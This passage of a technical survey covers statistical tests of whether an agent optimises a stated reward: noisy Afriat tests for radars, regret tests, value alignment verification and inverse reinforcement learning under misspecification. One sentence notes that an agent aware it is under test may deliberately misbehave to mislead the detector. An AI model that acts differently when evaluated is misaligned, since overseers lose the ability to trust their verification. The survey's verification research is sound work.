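$$M=\max_{s\ne t}\;\alpha_t\cdot(\epsilon_t-\epsilon_s).$$

If the agent is optimal, its true actions satisfy Afriat's inequalities for some $u_t$ and $\lambda_t$. Replacing the true actions with the measured ones changes each cost difference by $\alpha_t\cdot(\epsilon_t-\epsilon_s)$, which is at most $M$. A relaxation of $M$ is therefore enough for the measured actions to pass, so $\Phi^*\le M$ (or $\Phi^*=0$ if $M$ is negative).

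The observer cannot see $M$, but can simulate it many times from the prices and the noise distribution. The detector rejects optimality if the simulated probability that $M$ exceeds $\Phi^*$ is at most the chosen level $\gamma$. For an optimal agent, $\Phi^*$ is no larger than $M$, and $M$ falls in the top $\gamma$ fraction of its distribution with probability at most $\gamma$, so the detector wrongly rejects any optimal agent with probability at most $\gamma$.

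If the errors in the camera hours are independent and normal, each of the two noise terms has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10}\,\sigma$, and the detector rejects at the 5% level when $\Phi^*$ exceeds $6.2\sigma$. The record's p-value is 0.0016 with $\sigma=0.1$, so the detector rejects it, but rises to 0.11 with $\sigma=0.2$, so the record passes. The detector rejects this record for any $\sigma$ below 0.16, a higher cutoff than Varian's test gives.

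Krishnamurthy and colleagues also give a formula for normal noise that is meant to replace the simulation. It gives a lower bound on the probability that $M$ exceeds $\Phi^*$. If the bound is above 5%, the record passes. If it is below 5%, the true probability may still be above 5%, so the formula cannot justify a rejection. With 20 periods, the gap between the bound and the true probability may be wide, because the formula has 20 factors while $M$ is the largest of 380 differences.

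### Why false acceptances have no cap

The distribution of $M$ depends on the prices and the noise but not on the agent. Since $\Phi^*$ is below $M$ whenever the agent is optimal, the test can limit false rejections. When the agent is not optimal, $\Phi^*$ has no corresponding lower limit. An agent that wastes very little produces very small violations, and noise can hide even large ones.

If the agent is optimal, then $\Phi^*\le M$. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also claim the converse in their proof, and Krishnamurthy's monograph repeats the claim, but the converse is false. Suppose the observer overestimates the toy hours on the first day by one, and so records a purchase of (2, 2) instead of (1, 2), but measures the second day correctly. The recorded purchase would have been too expensive on the second day, so the cycle disappears and $\Phi^*=0$, while $M=1$. The condition holds, although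 the program is not optimal. The cap on false rejections still holds because it relies only on optimality implying $\Phi^*\le M$.

The abstract of the radar paper states a tight bound on the Type-II error, but the theorem bounds the Type-I error. "Tight" in the theorem means that $\Phi^*$ gives the fewest false rejections of all the statistics between $\Phi^*$ and $M$. Having fewer false rejections is a doubtful advantage once their rate is below the bound, because a smaller statistic also leads to more false acceptances. The detector is already conservative, since in the two-day example it rejects an optimal program at most 2.5% of the time at a nominal level of 5%.

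For the program in the example, which could save 1 each day, the false acceptance rate depends heavily on the noise:

| Standard deviation of the noise (hours) | Rejection threshold for $\Phi^*$ | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.31 | about 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 1.24 | 98.5% |

### Choosing the constraints

An observer who sets the prices can make waste easier to detect, but some prices make the test useless even without noise. Suppose the program has the same budget every day and spends all of it, and all prices fall on the second day. The program can still afford its first purchase on the second day, but it could not have afforded its second purchase on the first day. No cycle is possible, so every program passes. The test is informative only if the budgets cross, so that each allows a purchase that the other rules out.

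The false acceptance rate also depends on the ratio between the two prices. Suppose the program always buys two hours on the more expensive line and one on the cheaper, whatever the prices. If the more expensive hour costs $k$ times as much as the cheaper one, the program could save $k-1$ times the cheaper hourly price each day. The noise in each comparison also grows with $k$, but more slowly at first. With $\sigma=0.2$, raising the price ratio from 2 to 4 cuts the false acceptance rate from 98.5% to 51%, and a ratio of 10 cuts it to 22%. No ratio brings it below about 11%, so to reduce it further the observer would need more days or a better meter.

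For the radar, Krishnamurthy and colleagues search for good prices (which they call probes) by simulation. With three drones and 20 periods, they have 60 prices to choose. At each step, the algorithm shifts each price up or down at random by a small amount and estimates the false acceptance rate with those shifts and with the opposite shifts. It then adjusts the prices in the direction that lowers the rate. This takes two estimates per step, however many prices there are, but it may settle on a local minimum. The cap on false rejections still holds because the observer recomputes the distribution of $M$ for the new prices.

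The search requires a model of how a non-optimal agent would respond to each set of prices. The observer cannot get this model from the radar under test without already knowing that the radar is not optimal, so it has to choose a kind of non-optimal agent to simulate.

### The radar simulations

Krishnamurthy and colleagues first ran the test without noise. They simulated radars that maximised known utilities in response to 50 random probes, and all the radars passed, as the theorem guarantees. They report that radars that responded at random failed "with high probability", but give no figure.

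They then added noise to a simulation with three drones and 20 periods. One radar maximised a fixed utility, and the other divided its time at random. With little noise, the detector separated the two easily. At $\sigma=0.1$, the two radars' test results were almost identical, so randomly chosen probes could not distinguish them.

The third experiment kept $\sigma=0.1$ and optimised the probes:

| Part of the experiment | Setting |
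|---|---|
| Non-optimal radar | Maximises a utility whose weights on the three drones change at random every period |
| Significance level | 5% |
| Simulated draws of the noise maximum $M$ | 1,000 |
| Trials for each estimate of the false acceptance rate | 100 |
| Steps of the search | 200 |
| False acceptance rate at the start | 1 |
| False acceptance rate at the end | about 0.2 |

The starting rate shows how rarely the detector rejects radars that are not optimising. A test that ignored the data and rejected 5% of radars at random would have a false acceptance rate of 0.95. The improvement to 0.2 is large compared with the sampling error of 100 trials, about four percentage points, but it applies only to radars whose priorities change completely from one period to the next. A radar with small lapses would pass more often, and the simulation does not measure how much more often. Krishnamurthy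 and colleagues do not report a measured false rejection rate for the optimised probes.

It is also unclear how the optimised probes achieved the improvement. Krishnamurthy and colleagues set the budget to 1 because its size makes no difference to Afriat's theorem without noise, but it does matter when the noise has a fixed size. Halving every price under a fixed budget doubles the purchases, so errors of the same size distort them less. The search as they state it allows any non-negative prices, and they do not report the prices it found. Some of the gain may therefore come from lower prices overall and not from more revealing comparisons. A real radar could not keep increasing its purchases as prices fall, because its fractions of time cannot add up to more than one.

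### Groups of agents

Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*, extend the detector to groups such as drone swarms. A group is Pareto-efficient if no member could do better without another doing worse. Their null hypothesis is that the group maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with fixed weights, under a shared budget. They compute $\Phi^*$ for each member, take the largest, and compare it with the largest noise term over all members. The false rejection rate again stays below $\gamma$. They correct the earlier theorem by claiming only that optimality implies a small statistic, not the reverse. They do not prove a bound on the false acceptance rate.

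Their inequalities contain no term that links one member to another, so the test amounts to a separate Afriat test for each. Groups that are not coordinating can pass it. Take two sorting programs that face the same prices as before:

| | Day 1, prices (1, 2) | Day 2, prices (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| First program buys | (1, 2) | (1, 1.5) |
| Second program buys | (1, 1) | (1.5, 1) |
| Joint cost of these purchases | 8 | 7.5 |
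| Joint cost of the other day's purchases | 7.5 | 7 |

Each program passes on its own. Together, they could have saved 0.5 on each day by making the other day's purchases, so the group's choices form a strict cycle. No weighted sum with fixed weights can explain this record. It is consistent with Pareto efficiency only if the weights may change from day to day, and the test then cannot distinguish a coordinated group from programs that each optimise separately with their own budgets. The cap on false rejections still holds, but even perfect measurements would not prevent the test from falsely accepting such programs as a coordinated group.

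### What the detector takes for granted

The cap on false rejections holds only if the observer knows the noise distribution. If the true standard deviation in the camera example is 0.2 but the observer assumes 0.1, the threshold is half what it should be, and the detector can reject an optimal program up to 16% of the time instead of 2.5%. The noise must also be independent of the action, which would not be true of a meter whose errors grow with the number of hours.

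The observer must also know the constraints exactly. Krishnamurthy and colleagues give a second version of the detector for noisy prices and exactly measured responses, but say they cannot analyse the case where both are noisy. A shopper's budget is a fact about the shopper, but for radars even the form of the constraint is an assumption, because it comes from a model of how the radar tracks targets.

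A radar that knows it is under test may deliberately respond badly, so that the detector rejects it even though it is an optimiser. In *Adversarial Radar Inference*, Krishnamurthy (2020) raises the related question of how to design a sensor that optimises but only barely passes Afriat's test.

Finally, the utility has to stay the same throughout the record. The "non-optimal" radar in the third simulation maximised a different utility in each period. A rejection can therefore mean that the agent was not optimising, or that it was optimising a utility that changed. If the observer suspects a change at a particular date, testing the periods before and after it separately can help to distinguish the two, although a cycle is less likely to appear in a shorter record.

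## Testing one stated reward by the return it yields

Afriat's inequalities do not specify a utility function, so they test hypothesis (a). An observer can test hypothesis (b) directly by measuring the agent's regret, which is zero exactly when the agent is optimal for the stated reward. To do this, the observer needs a fully specified reward and must know, or be able to sample, how the environment responds to each action.

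### Regret as a test statistic

In a Markov decision process with $H$ steps, the agent is in some state $s$ at step $h$, takes an action $a$ and collects the reward $r_h(s,a)$. The environment then moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the step, the state and the action. One run of $H$ steps is an episode, and its return is the sum of its rewards. If $J^\pi(r)$ is the mean return of policy $\pi$ under the reward $r$, and $J^*(r)$ is the highest mean return of any policy, the regret is

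$$\rho(r)=J^*(r)-J^\pi(r).$$

For the sorting program, each step is a choice between taking another photograph and giving an answer, and the state is how far the photographs so far favour one answer over the other. Regret measures waste that NIAS and NIAC do not detect. One earlier program passed both tests by taking one photograph of each toy part and three of each aircraft part, at a cost of 0.1 per photograph, with each photograph right 80% of the time. If the number of photographs is unlimited, the best policy is to continue until one answer leads by two for toy parts and by three for aircraft parts. That policy has a cost of 0.412 per toy part and 0.577 per aircraft part, compared with 0.500 and 0.924 for the program. The program's regret is therefore 0.088 on the toy line and 0.347 on the aircraft line. To calculate regret, the observer has to know how reliable the camera is and solve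 the agent's own problem, which the NIAS and NIAC inequalities did not require.

Usually the observer has only a sample of returns. Suppose each tray of parts counts as one episode and earns a score between 0 and 1. The best achievable mean score is 0.80, and the program averages 0.74 over 1,000 trays, so its estimated regret is 0.06. Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of $n$ independent scores exceeds its true mean by more than

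$$m=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

with probability at most $\alpha$, and the same holds for falling short. With $\alpha=5\%$ and 1,000 trays, the margin $m$ is 0.039. The regret is then at least 0.021, and the observer can reject the null hypothesis that it is zero.

That null hypothesis is too strict to certify. Even a regret of 0.0001 violates it, and a long enough record will expose the violation, although it may be too small to matter. The observer can instead test whether regret is at most some tolerance $\Delta$, rejecting that hypothesis if the estimate exceeds $\Delta+m$ and certifying it if the estimate is at most $\Delta-m$. A separate one-sided bound puts the program's regret at no more than 0.099, so the observer can certify the program as optimal within 0.10, but the verdict is undecided at a tolerance of 0.05. Both error rates stay at or below 5%, as in the earlier three-way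 test.

A margin of 0.01 requires about 15,000 trays. For the test to have a 95% chance of rejecting a program, the program's true regret must exceed the tolerance by two margins. With 1,000 trays, two margins is 0.077, and detecting an excess of 0.01 with the same probability takes about 60,000 trays. If the standard deviation of the scores is 0.2, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of 0.01 with only about 1,100 trays.

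An observer who can see every state and action has a better statistic than the total score. Let $V^*_h(s)$ be the best expected return from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^*_h(s,a)$ the best expected return after taking action $a$ there. The difference $V^*_h(s)-Q^*_h(s,a)$ is the expected return lost by that decision. Regret is the expected sum of these losses over an episode, and the rest of the variation in scores comes from luck in how the environment responds. An optimal agent's losses are all zero, so one correctly recorded mistake refutes exact optimality with no risk of a false rejection. The observer still needs many episodes to test whether regret is within a tolerance, because mistakes may be rare.

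Interpreting the tolerance requires a scale, such as the regret of an agent that chooses at random. If a program that labels at random would average 0.50, its regret is 0.30, so a tolerance of 0.10 equals a third of the difference between random labelling and the best possible performance.

### When the best return is also uncertain

The example took the best achievable mean, $J^*$, as known to be 0.80. An observer who can only experiment with the environment must estimate it too. Searching a simulator for a good policy gives a lower bound on $J^*$. This bound can support a rejection, since the agent did worse than a policy known to exist, but it cannot support a certificate, because the search may have missed a better policy.

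Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, provide an algorithm for this case with guarantees on the number of samples. They start from the feasible set of rewards for the observed agent (their "expert"), where each reward is either in or out. Suppose a diner chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. The feasible set excludes a reward that gives 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup. It also excludes a reward that gives 1 to the cake and 0 to everything else, although the diner's regret is 0.01 under the first reward and 1 under the second. They therefore grade each reward by this regret, which they call its "(non)compatibility", and accept the reward if the regret is at most $\Delta$. They also cover an agent known to be imperfect, with a regret between $L$ and $U$. The grade is then the distance from the agent's regret to that interval, so an agent that performs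 better than claimed also counts against the reward.

Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, first explores the environment without using the agent's record. For a single stated reward, its exploration method keeps an optimistic estimate of each action's value and lowers it as evidence accumulates. This gives the upper bound a certificate requires, one that approaches the true value of $J^*$. The algorithm then averages the stated reward over the agent's recorded episodes, subtracts this average from the estimate of $J^*$, and accepts the stated reward if the difference is at most a threshold $\eta$.

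The guarantee is of the "probably approximately correct" kind. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the true regret for every reward under consideration at once. This is a statement about estimation, but it converts directly into error rates for the test, which depend on where the observer puts the threshold:

| Threshold $\eta$ | False rejection rate at most $\delta$ if the true regret is | False acceptance rate at most $\delta$ if the true regret is |
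|---|---|---|
| $\Delta-\varepsilon$ | at most $\Delta-2\varepsilon$ | above $\Delta$ |
| $\Delta$ | at most $\Delta-\varepsilon$ | above $\Delta+\varepsilon$ |
| $\Delta+\varepsilon$ | at most $\Delta$ | above $\Delta+2\varepsilon$ |

Every row leaves a band of width $2\varepsilon$ in which one of the errors has no useful limit. The observer can move the band, but narrowing it requires more data. Because the guarantee covers all the rewards at once, the observer can test several stated rewards on the same record without further correction.

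For a finite list of $|\mathcal R|$ rewards, the proof requires $\frac{2H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{4|\mathcal R|}{\delta}$ recorded episodes. The constant is too small by a factor of four, because it is derived for returns with a range of $H$, and rewards between $-1$ and 1 give returns a range of $2H$. After correcting this and scaling returns to lie between 0 and 1, testing a single stated reward with $\varepsilon=0.02$ and $\delta=5\%$ takes about 21,900 episodes. This is more than the 15,000 above because half of $\delta$ is allotted to the estimate of $J^*$, and the other half has to cover errors in both directions.

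Unlike this figure, the number of exploration episodes depends on the number of states. For one reward, it grows roughly as $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ with $S$ states and $A$ actions. The theorem omits constants and logarithmic factors from this expression, so an observer cannot use it to calculate how much exploration is enough. For linear Markov decision processes, in which $d$ known features determine both the rewards and the transitions, Lazzati and colleagues replace the number of states with $d$ throughout.

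These guarantees require exploration. Lazzati and colleagues describe an environment with two steps in which the agent always takes the same action. The other action might lead to a state with a higher reward or might change nothing. The agent's regret is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and even an infinitely long record of its behaviour cannot distinguish them. Similarly, if the sorting program never takes a second photograph, its record contains no evidence of how much a second one would help. For observers who cannot experiment, Lazzati and colleagues define the lowest and highest regret consistent with what the data reveal about the environment. A cautious observer would reject only if the lowest regret exceeds the tolerance and certify only if the highest is within it.

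### One reward or the whole feasible set

Much of the theory of inverse reinforcement learning asks for more, namely an estimate of the entire feasible set. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the observer a simulator that can be started in any state and returns both the next state and the agent's action. They measure accuracy by the Hausdorff distance, which is small if every reward in the true set is close to one in the estimated set and vice versa. In the worst case, they show, any method needs a number of queries of at least the order of

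$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\Bigl(\ln\frac1\delta+S\Bigr),$$

and simply sampling all states and actions equally often achieves this up to logarithmic factors. The requirement grows with the square of the number of states, whereas exploration for one stated reward grows in proportion to it. (The figures are not directly comparable, since one counts single queries and the other whole episodes, and $\varepsilon$ measures a distance between rewards in one and a regret in the other.)

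A construction from Lazzati and colleagues shows why the feasible set is so much harder to learn. An agent faces one of $S$ equally likely states and makes a single choice. Action 1 earns the same unknown reward $\theta$ in every state, and action 2 earns nothing. If the agent always takes action 1, every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If it takes action 2 in just one state, only $\theta=0$ is feasible. An observer who wants the feasible set must therefore check every state, even in this simple linear problem. But under a stated reward of $\theta=1$, that deviation adds only $1/S$ to the agent's regret, or one millionth if there are a million states.

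Restricting the set can also make it sensitive to small estimation errors. For unrestricted rewards, Metelli and colleagues prove that a small error in the transition probabilities produces only a small error in the set. This fails under some common restrictions, such as requiring rewards to depend only on the state, and it fails if the observer requires optimal actions to beat all others by a fixed margin, as in the repair that excludes constant costs from NIAS and NIAC. In one of their examples, a slight error in a transition probability makes the estimated set empty although the true one is not, so an observer who treated an empty set as a rejection would reject an optimal agent.

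Later work has removed the need for a simulator. In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) learn from a fixed set of recorded trajectories labelled with the agent's choices, or from active exploration. They measure accuracy only on states that a policy visits, and reach nearly optimal sample sizes. They also show that the distance between two problems can be zero under an earlier metric even when their feasible rewards are far apart. For hypothesis (b), though, the observer needs to know about only one reward.

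### What a parametric model buys

A model of how the agent makes mistakes can reduce the problem to estimating a few numbers. In entropy-regularised inverse reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness, weighted by $\beta$. It then chooses an action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$, so mistakes become exponentially rarer as the return they lose grows. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and estimate the weights $\theta$ from $n$ episodes.

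They prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, as does the excess mismatch between the predicted and actual distributions of trajectories. Earlier guarantees for such methods fell only as $1/\sqrt n$. Their result also does not assume that the agent visits every state often enough. When the environment is deterministic and the model is correct, no estimator can achieve a better rate than $\beta d/n$ for the squared error. The $1/n$ rate does not make similar objectives easier to tell apart, because the unsquared error still falls as $1/\sqrt n$. Halving the difference the observer wants to detect therefore still requires four times as many episodes, as it did with regret. The gain is that $d$ replaces the number of states, and a single set of weights an infinite set of rewards.

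Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study estimation and do not propose a test, but the classical normal approximation that they quote leads to one. In the deterministic case with a correct model, the statistic

$$\frac{n}{\beta}\,(\hat\theta-\theta_0)^{\mathsf T}\,\mathsf H\,(\hat\theta-\theta_0)$$

has approximately a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom if the stated weights $\theta_0$ are right. The matrix $\mathsf H$ measures how strongly behaviour responds to each weight.

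This test has a different null hypothesis from the regret test. For example, suppose a program sees each part clearly but chooses its label with the randomness described above, with $\beta=1$ and a stated loss of 2 for an error. The model predicts that it labels 88.1% of parts correctly. If it labels 85% of 1,000 parts correctly, the estimated loss is 1.73 and the statistic is 7.4, which exceeds the 5% threshold of 3.84, so the observer rejects the stated loss. If it labels 91% correctly, the estimated loss is 2.31 and the statistic is 10.3. The observer rejects the stated loss again, even though the program makes fewer mistakes and has lower regret, and would also reject it if the program made no mistakes at all.

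The observer can infer only the ratio of the weights to $\beta$ from behaviour, and so must know $\beta$ to test the weights themselves. If the model is wrong, the guarantees still hold, but for the best-fitting weights, which may differ from the agent's own. The test may therefore reject a correct objective because the model of the agent's mistakes is wrong.

### Asking the agent questions

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) lets the observer question the agent rather than only watch it. The aim is to find the shortest "driver's test", the smallest set of questions that separates agents who share the observer's reward from those who do not, while keeping both the false acceptance rate (the paper's "false positive rate") and the false rejection rate below chosen limits. An agent is $\varepsilon$-value aligned if its regret is at most $\varepsilon$ from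 every possible starting state. This is stricter than a limit on average regret, because a program that mishandles one rare kind of part can have a low average and still fail.

Their main theorem concerns exact alignment and assumes a rational agent, meaning one that takes only actions that are optimal for its own reward. That reward must be a weighted sum of $k$ features that the observer also knows. Any one of these kinds of question is then sufficient:

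| What the observer asks for | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| The agent's reward weights | 1 |
| Its reward in particular states | at most $k$ |
| The value it assigns to states and actions | at most $k(d_{\max}+1)$, where $d_{\max}$ is the largest number of states that can follow one action |
| Which of two trajectories it prefers | grows with the logarithm of the precision required |

The observer works out in advance which actions are optimal in each state under the stated reward, and writes one linear inequality for each pair of an optimal and a non-optimal action. An agent whose weights satisfy every inequality strictly will never take a non-optimal action; strictness is needed to exclude an agent with zero weights. Many inequalities follow from others, so the observer can discard them. In a small grid world where the agent should reach a goal, avoid water and not dawdle, two preference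 questions are enough.

Such questions can expose an agent that passes every test of hypothesis (a). An earlier program's stated objective weighted missed faults and false alarms equally, but the program treated rejecting a sound part as ten times worse than releasing a faulty one. The observer could ask whether it would rather release two faulty parts or reject one sound part. The method assumes that the same reward determines the program's answer and its behaviour. This follows from the rationality assumption but may not be true of a real program.

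Passing the test proves that an agent is aligned, but an aligned agent can still fail. Suppose two actions are equally good under the stated reward and a third is worse. An agent that ranks one of the good actions highest and the other lowest will never take the third action, but it fails the test because ranking the third action above a good one violates an inequality. If each state has a single optimal action, this cannot happen and the test is exact.

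Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of samples can verify exact alignment if the observer can only sample actions from an agent that need not be rational. Even an agent that acts at random has some chance of answering every question correctly. A program that errs on one part in 1,000 passes a 1,000-part test 37% of the time, and the observer needs about 3,000 parts to reduce that to 5%. For this case, Brown and colleagues compare three rules for choosing the states in which to query the agent. All three avoid false rejections, because an agent fails only by taking a non-optimal action, but they allow false acceptances. In random grid worlds, asking for weights or preferences gave perfect accuracy, and the best of the three rules was nearly perfect. That rule queries the agent along a few trajectories chosen to be as informative as possible about the reward. Another rule, which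 picks single states, needed fewer questions but accepted more misaligned agents.

Brown and colleagues also used a driving simulator to try the harder case in which the observer cannot write down a reward and can only express preferences. With a simulated human, the best tests classified every agent correctly, and one of them used only six of the 100 preferences collected. More than 50 preferences brought little further improvement. A pilot study with real human preferences produced a test with 72% accuracy. Accuracy combines the two error rates, which Brown and colleagues plot separately only in an appendix, for the wider set of experiments. It also depends on the mix of agents tested. If 72% of the agents were misaligned, a test that rejected every agent would also be 72% accurate.

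According to another of their theorems, an observer who can design the environments needs only two to verify approximate alignment across infinitely many. The observer scales the stated reward so that the best state is worth 1 and the worst 0. In every other state, the agent can either stay for ever or accept a gamble that sends it permanently to the best or the worst state. If a state's stated reward is 0.9, for example, the agent should refuse an 85% chance of the best state and accept a 95% chance. One environment sets the chance of the best state 0.05 below each state's stated reward, and the other sets it 0.05 above. An agent that always stays in the first environment and always gambles in the second must value every state within 0.05 of its stated reward.

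The count of two queries understates how much the observer asks of the agent, since each query covers the agent's choice in every state. The theorem is also stated for environments with different discount factors (the factor $\gamma$ by which a reward loses weight with each step of delay). But its proof requires rewards to match within $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/2$, so the observer must design the test for the largest discount factor in the family. The example's accuracy of 0.05 guarantees a regret of at most 1 when $\gamma$ is 0.9, but at most 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

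### Testing a policy instead of a reward

*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) starts from a specified policy instead of a reward. An observer has a hypothesis about how another agent chooses its actions and tests whether the observed actions could have been chosen that way. The test can combine several measures of the mismatch between the actions and the hypothesis into one statistic. During the interaction, the observer learns how that statistic would be distributed if the hypothesis were true.

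Testing whether the agent follows a specified policy requires neither a reward nor an optimal policy, but it does not directly test whether the agent optimises the stated reward. Several policies can be optimal, so an optimal agent fails if the observer has specified a different one. An agent that passes is optimal only to the extent that the specified policy is. The test also weighs differences by how easily they can be detected, rather than by how much return is lost. If the hypothesis says that the sorting program labels 80% of parts correctly and it actually labels 90% correctly, a long record will lead to a rejection. A rare but disastrous error may barely change the action frequencies, whereas a regret test would weigh it by the lost return.

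## What a pass or a failure says about the true objective

Suppose the sorting program labels 80% of toy parts and 90% of aircraft parts correctly, and the observer has enough data to ignore sampling error. The program passes the test of the stated losses, 2 for toys and 6 for aircraft parts. It would also pass with losses of 3 and 9, 1 and 1.1, or any other pair in which the loss for aircraft parts is at least as large as the loss for toys. For symmetric losses, NIAC reduces to $(L_2-L_1)(q_2-q_1)\ge0$, where only the sign of $L_2-L_1$ matters. The observer has therefore confirmed only the order of the two losses, not their stated values.

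Outside knowledge narrows the range. If the observer knows that raising accuracy from 80% to 90% costs the program 0.4 in extra photographs, the 80% strategy is right for toys only if $L_1\le4$, and the 90% strategy is right for aircraft parts only if $L_2\ge4$. That rules out losses of 1 and 1.1, but 3 and 9 still fit as well as 2 and 6 do. Extra lines with known losses can also narrow the range. If the program's accuracy on aircraft parts falls strictly between its accuracies on lines with losses of 5 and 7, then $L_2$ lies between 5 and 7.

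### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Some differences between rewards never show in optimal behaviour, however much the observer knows about the environment. The best-known example is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and change the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ to

$$R_2(s,a,s')=R_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

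where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The potential added on entering a state is subtracted again on leaving it, so over an endless run everything cancels except $-\Phi(s_0)$, the potential of the starting state. Every policy's return changes by this same amount, and the ranking of policies stays as it was.

For instance, suppose the program gains 0.5 in reward whenever a photograph widens the lead of one answer over the other, and loses 0.5 whenever a photograph narrows it. When the program answers, it also loses 0.5 for each point of lead that remains. Without discounting, these gains and losses cancel on every part, so the program behaves exactly as it would without them.

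*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other: potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and a redistribution of reward among the possible next states that keeps the average for each action the same.

If only the optimal policies have to agree, far more reward functions qualify. We can choose any new value for each state and set the rewards so that the optimal actions attain it and all others fall short by any amount. So an agent that never makes a certain mistake gives no evidence of whether it regards the mistake as trivial or catastrophic.

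This ambiguity does not invalidate a test of the stated reward in the tested environment, because an agent with zero regret under one of these rewards has zero regret under all of them. But it matters if an observer wants to predict what the agent will do in a different environment.

### How a second environment can identify the reward

Cao and colleagues work out what a second environment adds when the agent is entropy-regularised, with $\beta$ again the weight on randomness. In a single environment with transition probabilities $T$, the rewards that explain a policy $\pi$ are exactly

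$$f(s,a)=\beta\ln\pi(a|s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,v(s')+v(s),$$

one for each choice of the function $v$, which gives the value of being in each state. The policy alone does not separate what the agent gains now from what it expects later. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers and the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$, so $n$ numbers remain free.

Two environments with different discount factors or transition probabilities usually remove this freedom. Suppose the program can label a part at once for a reward $x$, or wait one step for a clearer photograph and then earn $y$, with no other rewards. The discount factor $\gamma$ is the probability that the part is still on the conveyor belt after that step. With $\beta=1$, the log-odds of labelling at once are $x-\gamma y$. If the program labels at once 75% of the time when $\gamma=0.9$ and 82% of the time when $\gamma=0.5$,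 the log-odds are about 1.1 and 1.5. Subtracting gives $0.4y=0.4$, so $y=1$ and $x=2$.

Cao and colleagues prove that, in general, if the two environments differ enough, at most one reward explains both policies, up to an added constant. They warn that the calculation can be sensitive to estimation errors. In the example, the error in the estimate of $y$ can be five times the error in the log-odds, and with discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89 it could be 200 times.

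Sometimes no reward explains both policies, and the second environment then refutes the model. How often this can happen depends on the number of actions. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, two policies have $2n(k-1)$ free parameters and a reward has $nk-1$, up to an additive constant, so a shared reward exists only if the policies satisfy $n(k-2)+1$ equations. With two actions, there is only one equation regardless of the number of states, so there is little chance of refuting the model.

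Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend results of this kind from finite problems to very general state and action spaces. These results all rely on the agent's randomness, because how often it makes a mistake indicates how much reward the mistake loses. If the agent is strictly optimal, an observer learns only which action is best. Cao and colleagues cite work by Amin and Singh showing that an observer can still identify a reward that depends only on the state, up to its scale and a constant, by watching such an agent in several suitably chosen environments.

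### Wrong assumptions about how the agent chooses

Identification also requires a correct model of how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. Skalse and Abate examine what happens when the model is wrong. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's value. If an observer wrongly assumes this model, the inferred reward will still have the right optimal policies as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The inferred reward will rank all policies correctly only if the agent really is Boltzmann-rational, although the observer may be wrong about how noisy the agent is.

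The assumption of strict optimality tolerates no error. This follows almost directly from Skalse and Abate's definitions, which consider only agents whose behaviour would be optimal for some reward. If such an agent is not optimising its own reward, the observer must attribute a different one to it. This is exactly what happens in a misleading pass under hypothesis (a), where some objective explains the record but is not the agent's.

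In those results, an inferred reward is either right or wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how wrong it is. Their distance between two rewards is unaffected by shaping, redistribution or scale. It is 0 when the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. They show that an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can move the inferred reward by a distance of almost 1, for any model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward.

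This can happen when a program has almost nothing at stake. With a loss of 0.01 per mistake and $\beta=1$, a Boltzmann-rational program labels 50.25% of parts correctly. With a loss of $-0.01$, it slightly prefers mistakes and labels 49.75% correctly. An error of half a percentage point in the record therefore reverses the inferred preference, and opposite preferences are the maximum distance apart. The observer can avoid this problem if they can put a lower and an upper limit on the part of the reward that affects the ranking of policies. A Boltzmann-rational agent with a very different reward must then behave measurably differently.

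Errors in the discount factor are more troublesome. Skalse and Abate prove that any such error, however small, can put the inferred reward about 0.5 away from the true one, and likewise for any error in the transition probabilities. (They describe rewards at this distance as nearly unrelated. By their formula, unrelated rewards are 0.71 apart, but 0.5 is still a large error.)

The reason is that an observer who assumes $\gamma=0.99$ cannot distinguish a reward from versions of it altered by potential shaping. If the true factor is 0.98, the shaping no longer cancels and leaves an extra reward of $0.01\,\Phi(s')$, which is 10 for a state with a potential of 1,000. If all rewards are known to lie between $-1$ and 1, the potential is at most 200 and the extra reward at most 2, which is still as large as the whole reward range. With an assumed factor of 0.90 and a true factor of 0.89, the extra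 reward is at most 0.2.

These are worst cases, and one pair of rewards is enough to establish each. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the allowed rewards may remove some of the bad pairs. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also construct small biases that lead to arbitrarily large errors, but they identify conditions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model. Skalse and Abate object that those conditions include a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack.

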